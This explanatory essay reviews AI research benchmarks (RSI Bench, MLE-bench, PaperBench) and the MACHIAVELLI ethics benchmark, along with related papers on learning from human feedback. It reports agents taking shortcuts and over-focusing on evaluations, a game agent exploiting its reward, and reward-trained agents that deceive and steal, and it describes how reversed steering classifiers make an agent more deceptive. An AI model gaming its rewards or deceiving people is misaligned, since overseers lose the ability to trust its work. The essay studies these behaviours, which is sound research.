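*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, December 2026) presents a benchmark that comes closer to the research itself. Its 45 tasks are drawn from the development of language models, such as choosing training data, designing a model's architecture and making models cheaper to run. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them. About 60 AI researchers contributed to the tasks for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests.

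The agent starts with a working solution, the baseline, and tries to improve it with at most 12 hours' use of an H100, a powerful GPU. It can check its progress as often as it likes, but its score comes from a hidden test. The score is the share of the distance it covers between the baseline and the best result possible in theory:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent's result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{baseline}}$$

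On one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems. An agent that solves 74% has gained 63 of the 89 percentage points between the baseline and 100%, so its score is 71%.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average of the 13 models, at 29.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They object to tests like PaperBench because they measure whether an agent can do work that people already know how to check. Their own tasks have no known best answer.

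A score of 29.7% doesn't mean an agent can do 30% of what a researcher can. The top of the scale may be impossible to reach. OpenAI's language-model training test has a similar scale, where 100% would mean training a model in no time, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. The reviewers of RSI Bench also selected tasks that were still hard for the leading models, which partly explains the low scores. The tasks come with a clear goal and a script for measuring progress, so even a high score wouldn't show that an agent can choose what to work on.

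The reasons the agents failed may be more informative. Yi and Gosai found that they stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts. OpenAI saw similar problems when the GPT-5.6 models had to improve another model. They often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and sometimes focused too closely on the evaluation. Agents in PaperBench had also quit early and planned badly. Models have become much better at engineering since then, but their judgment about experiments still seems to hold them back.

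This result is consistent with OpenAI's High rating for the same model and its claim that its agents do three days' work for each day its researchers put in. The High threshold is about an assistant to a researcher, who can choose the problem, hand over the parts that agents do well and throw away results that look wrong. In RSI Bench, the agent works alone, and the tasks include areas where agents are weak, such as pre-training. Three days of agent work also doesn't necessarily save three days of research, since some of it may be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

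The 2024 prediction holds up fairly well for many open-ended tasks, but it does not extend to running a research program without people. That may change soon, as GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9% on RSI Bench and its successor, released less than three months later, scored 29.7%.

### The case for publishing the tests

Chan and colleagues published MLE-bench so that others could study what agents can do and more easily see how far AI companies might be speeding up their own research. They expected automated research to benefit areas such as healthcare, climate science and AI safety, but they shared the worry behind the Preparedness Framework that AI could improve too fast for people to keep up. Starace and colleagues added that companies might release new models with very little time to assess the risks or prepare safeguards. Outsiders have a better chance of anticipating these problems if they can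 run the tests themselves.

Cost limits who can run these tests. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU hours, at 24 hours per contest, plus the cost of the language model. One attempt at all 20 PaperBench papers with o1 cost about $8,000, and grading added about $1,300.

Models can also learn a test's data or solutions during training if these have been published. In early experiments for MLE-bench, the base version of GPT-4 saw the first few rows of data from a famous Kaggle contest about Titanic survivors and could continue the table. Nearly all the PaperBench papers have code online. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for this code to have affected the models of early 2025, but warned that later models might have learned solutions from it. They held back some other papers for use inside OpenAI.

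OpenAI's newer tests rely more on private material, including its own bugs and hardware. Models are less likely to have seen this material in training, but outsiders can't repeat the measurements and depend more on what OpenAI and the evaluators it invites choose to publish.

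## MACHIAVELLI and the earlier papers on human feedback and values

MACHIAVELLI is an earlier benchmark than MLE-bench and PaperBench, and it measures how an agent behaves while pursuing a goal rather than what the agent can do. Pan, Chan, Zou and colleagues introduced it in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, which they presented as a talk at ICML 2023. Chan is the second of ten authors and one of three equal contributors. Most of Chan's earlier papers also start from the difficulty of writing a scoring rule that captures what people want.

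### How MACHIAVELLI works

MACHIAVELLI consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, including *Battlemage*, *Undercover Agent* and *Trials of the Thief-Taker*. The games are text stories in which the player reads a scene and picks the main character's next move from a list. Players earn points and unlock achievements. The games have more than 572,000 scenes in total, and the team set aside 30 games for testing.

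*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that a choice in a given scene always leads to the same next scene. Fixed labels on the scenes are therefore enough to score any path through a game. Some labels mark 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing, killing, spying and breaking promises. Others record disutility, meaning that a character other than the player ends up worse off. A third group measures the player's power through physical impact, money, social influence and effect on others' well-being. The team had language models write the labels because half a million scenes were too many to label by hand.

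In an invented example, the player needs a merchant's ledger and can climb through his window and take it, pose as a tax inspector, or ask for it. Climbing through the window leads to a scene with labels for trespassing, stealing and disutility, and posing as an inspector leads to one with a label for deception. Asking does no harm, but the merchant refuses. If the ledger is worth 10 of the game's 200 points, an agent that steals it adds 5 percentage points to its reward and one to its count for each of the three harms.

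At the end of the game, the benchmark compares each count with the average for a player that chooses at random:

$$\text{harm score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent's count}}{\text{random player's average count}}$$

If the agent steals six times and the random player averages four, the agent's score for stealing is 150. The comparison adjusts for how violent a game is, because the random player also does more harm in violent games. It doesn't adjust for severity, so a white lie counts as much as a fraud. An agent that keeps the story going longer also has more opportunities to do harm.

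### The trade-off between points and harm

The 2023 experiments included agents trained purely to win points and agents based on GPT-4. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), the reward-trained agents were the best at reaching their goals but also behaved unethically most often, and GPT-4 showed a sharp trade-off too. The MACHIAVELLI team was more hopeful, concluding that an agent could be both competent and moral despite some tension between reward and ethics.

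Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the main comparisons on ten of the test games. They replaced GPT-4 with Llama 2 7B, a much weaker open model, and added their own method, labeled "steering" in the table. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and the random player's harm scores are 100 by definition.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
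| Random player | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward-trained | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Reward-trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Reward-trained with steering | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 with ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The reward-trained agent scored about two and a half times as many points as the random player and committed 62% more violations. It played a game over and over until it could estimate how many points each choice would eventually bring. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and tested it on that same game, whereas Llama 2 had no such practice.

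Individual games differed widely from the average. For killing, the reward-trained agent averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 190, so a few games must have had very high scores. Training for reward seems to make an agent exploit whatever a particular game rewards, rather than make it uniformly more ruthless.

The artificial conscience comes from the 2023 paper. It is a second model that reads each available choice and predicts how harmful it will be. If the prediction passes a threshold, the conscience takes a penalty off the choice's estimated value during training:

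$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,f_{\text{harm}}(s,a) > \gamma\,]$$

Here *Q* is the estimated value of choice *a* in scene *s*, *γ* is the threshold and *λ* is the penalty. If stealing the ledger has an estimated value of 10 and the best honest choice has a value of 7, a penalty of 5 lowers the value of stealing to 5, so the agent picks the honest choice. In the 2025 run, the penalty removed about nine-tenths of the violations above the random player's level and reduced the agent's points by only 7%.

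Steering changes the trained agent's choices during play without retraining it. Small classifiers, each trained to recognize one kind of harm, assign their own probabilities to the choices, and the program mixes these with the agent's. If the agent assigns stealing a probability of 80% and the classifier assigns it 10%, an equal mix gives 45%. The table shows results for an equal mix.

Mujtaba and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that steering improves on the conscience. The steered agent lost nearly half its points and committed only slightly fewer violations in total than the agent with a conscience. Steering did better against a single chosen harm. An agent steered away from deception had a deception score of 79, compared with 98 for the agent with a conscience. Steering also needs no retraining. However, the classifiers wrongly flagged many harmless choices, and turning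 the agent away from these probably lost it points.

The same technique can also make an agent more deceptive. When the classifiers were reversed to favor deception and given most of the weight, the deception score of the agent with a conscience rose from 98 to 162, above the 142 of the agent trained only for reward. Anyone who can adjust an agent's choices this way can undo its ethical training without retraining it.

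The ethical prompt was an instruction to be altruistic and humble and not to lie, steal or harm anyone. With it, Llama 2's violations fell by about 6%, but deception didn't improve. Llama 2 played hardly better than the random player to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a prompt would affect a capable agent. The prompt also left out the list of achievements, and its only question was which choice was most ethical, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could pursue a goal and behave well at the same time.

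### Objections to the benchmark

An agent that robs a merchant in a game about thieves may only be playing a role. The prompts for Llama 2 name the game and describe "your character", so a model could reasonably treat the scene as fiction. Mujtaba and colleagues concede that games don't capture the consequences of real decisions or their full complexity. A high harm score is therefore weak evidence that a model would deceive its users. This objection applies less to the reward-trained agents, because they learned their behavior from the points and had no instruction to play a villain.

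The labels are also open to question, since language models wrote them. The 2023 team reported that the models labeled better than human annotators. That is a good reason to prefer them to crowdworkers, but a language model may still share blind spots with the agents it grades.

Some games also reward misconduct. Mujtaba and colleagues found scenes where every choice was a violation, and others where the player had to commit one to progress. They tested an "oracle" that used the labels to avoid violations. Even when trying to avoid deception, it still deceived about a third as often as the random player. Zero violations is therefore not a realistic target, and an agent's score is best compared with those of other agents in the same games. The artificial conscience is the best reply to this objection, because the agent using it kept most of its points while doing far less harm.

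Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. Most people would consider lying instead of killing an improvement, but a simple count of violations may not show it.

### What became of MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI has stayed in use longer than the models first tested on it. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined which safety benchmarks simply reward models for being more capable. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes moral norms, correlated 82% with general capability. For MACHIAVELLI the correlation was about −50%, and scores varied little between models. Developers therefore can't expect a better score just from building a more capable model. But because most models score alike, the benchmark is of limited use for choosing between them.

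The Center for AI Safety, where Chan once worked, made MACHIAVELLI one of six tests in its Risk Index, which scores leading models from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. In the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro led the capability rankings but came ninth on risk. Because the index also covers resistance to jailbreaks and overconfidence on exam questions, a model's overall rank is weak evidence of how it behaves in MACHIAVELLI's games.

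*TextQuests* (2025) has models play 25 text adventure games and records both their progress and the harm they do. Without clues, GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through the games on average, with a harm score of 17.2, while Grok 4 got 31.2% of the way with a harm score of 30.4. Those models are now old, but the comparison supports the view in the 2023 MACHIAVELLI paper that an agent can do better in a game without doing more harm.

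### Predicting how viewers feel

In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, a forerunner of MACHIAVELLI's labels for well-being, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict how a video would affect its viewers. They were concerned that recommendation systems optimize for watch time because it is easy to measure, even though videos that make people angry or envious can also hold their attention. Chan is fifth of the nine authors, four of whom also worked on MACHIAVELLI.

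The team collected 61,046 clips averaging 14 seconds. About 13 people watched each one and chose the emotions they felt most strongly from a list of 27. For a second dataset, the team showed people pairs of clips and asked which was more pleasant.

The best model's top guess was among the viewers' three strongest emotions for 68.9% of the clips. Random guessing would get 11.1%, and always answering "amusement", which is a fairer baseline, gets 35.7%. On the pairs, the best model agreed with the viewers 86.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. Most of this ability came from earlier training on videos of human actions. Without that training, the same model scored 63.4%.

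The team kept only pairs on which at least eight of nine people agreed, which made them easier than real preferences. It also removed the sound so that models had to judge what happens in a clip without help from the music. Mazeika and colleagues warn that their paid online annotators may not represent other cultures, and they advise against using the data in products. The following year, MACHIAVELLI returned to studying well-being in text, with labels for how a player's choices affect other characters.

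### Learning from demonstrations and comments

An agent can go wrong when its reward only approximates the real goal. In a boat-racing video game, for example, one agent discovered that it could circle forever collecting bonus points and never finish the race. The 2021 BASALT contest therefore set four tasks in Minecraft with no reward: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning up animals and building a village house. People judged the results by comparing videos. The organizers wrote a report with entrants, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022), on which Chan is 14th of 16 authors.

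Chan's team, NotYourRL, came third of the ten teams that entered agents for all four tasks, and won a prize for the most creative research. It scored highest of any team at penning animals. On the site, Chan describes the method as a combination of human demonstrations and preference ratings. The team had planned to collect the ratings from people, but ran out of time and generated them by rule. The rule always ranked a human's clip above an agent's, an agent's above a random player's, and later moments above earlier ones.

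A model trained on these ratings predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but using it as a reward did not visibly improve the agents. The team suspected that the model could tell the clips apart without learning much about the task. The agents the team entered had learned only by imitating demonstrations, so their third place is not evidence that preference ratings help. Shah and colleagues thought real human ratings would probably have helped. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the next contest, which focused on fine-tuning large pretrained models from human feedback.

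A preference between two answers shows which one a person likes better but not what is wrong with the other. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), with Chan as third of six authors, used written comments instead. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, summarized 100 posts from the discussion site Reddit, and people wrote a comment on how to improve each summary. The model then produced 20 rewrites of each summary. A program chose the rewrite closest in meaning to the comment, on the theory that comments often describe what a better summary would contain. The team then trained GPT-3 on the 100 chosen rewrites.

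On 100 new posts, people preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. For GPT-3 without this training, the figure was 19%. The comments explain only part of that rise, because the figure was 44% when GPT-3 was trained on InstructGPT's first drafts. In a direct comparison, people preferred summaries from the model trained on rewrites to those from the model trained on drafts 57% of the time. InstructGPT had itself been trained on human feedback, so the full method depended on far more feedback than the 100 comments.

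The human summaries were also a modest standard, since Reddit users had written them for their own posts. The method needed a large model, too. In a separate test, models had to delete particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.7%. *Align Anything* (2024) used the same idea after these models were outdated, and trained a model to write the comments as well.

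### Training on odd web tables

*Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data* (Chan, Pieler and colleagues, 2022) is about few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Chan is the first of its five authors. Other researchers had found that training on many varied tasks improves this ability. The team wanted to take that idea to an extreme, which required far more tasks than anyone had written by hand, so it took them from tables on the web.

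Each row of a table becomes an example, with one column as the answer and the rest as the question. A table of keyboard shortcuts, for instance, becomes a task in which the model must predict what one shortcut does, given examples of what others do. The team made 413,299 tasks from 23,744 websites this way.

The team then trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on various selections of these tasks and tested it on 52 unrelated language tasks. More training tasks helped at first, but results got worse beyond 5,000. Variety mattered little. Tables from Google's support pages alone improved the average result by 7.5%, compared with 6.7% for 40 datasets that researchers had put together for language training. Tables of video game trivia worked about as well as a random mixture of tables from all the sites. The team also sorted 2,000 tasks by hand, and training on those it judged high-quality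 gave results less than 1% better than training on those it judged poor.

None of the test tasks was about software, so the model can't have gained from knowing Google's products. Chan and colleagues concluded that the training had taught it to make better use of the examples in a prompt, whatever their subject. They could not explain why training on some tables worked better than training on others.

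The lead of 7.5% over 6.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the support pages were the best of 20 websites the team tried, and the top result among 20 is usually partly due to luck. Other narrow selections did much worse, so the experiments don't show that training on any narrow dataset would work. Today's models are far larger and can learn from a few examples without this kind of special training.
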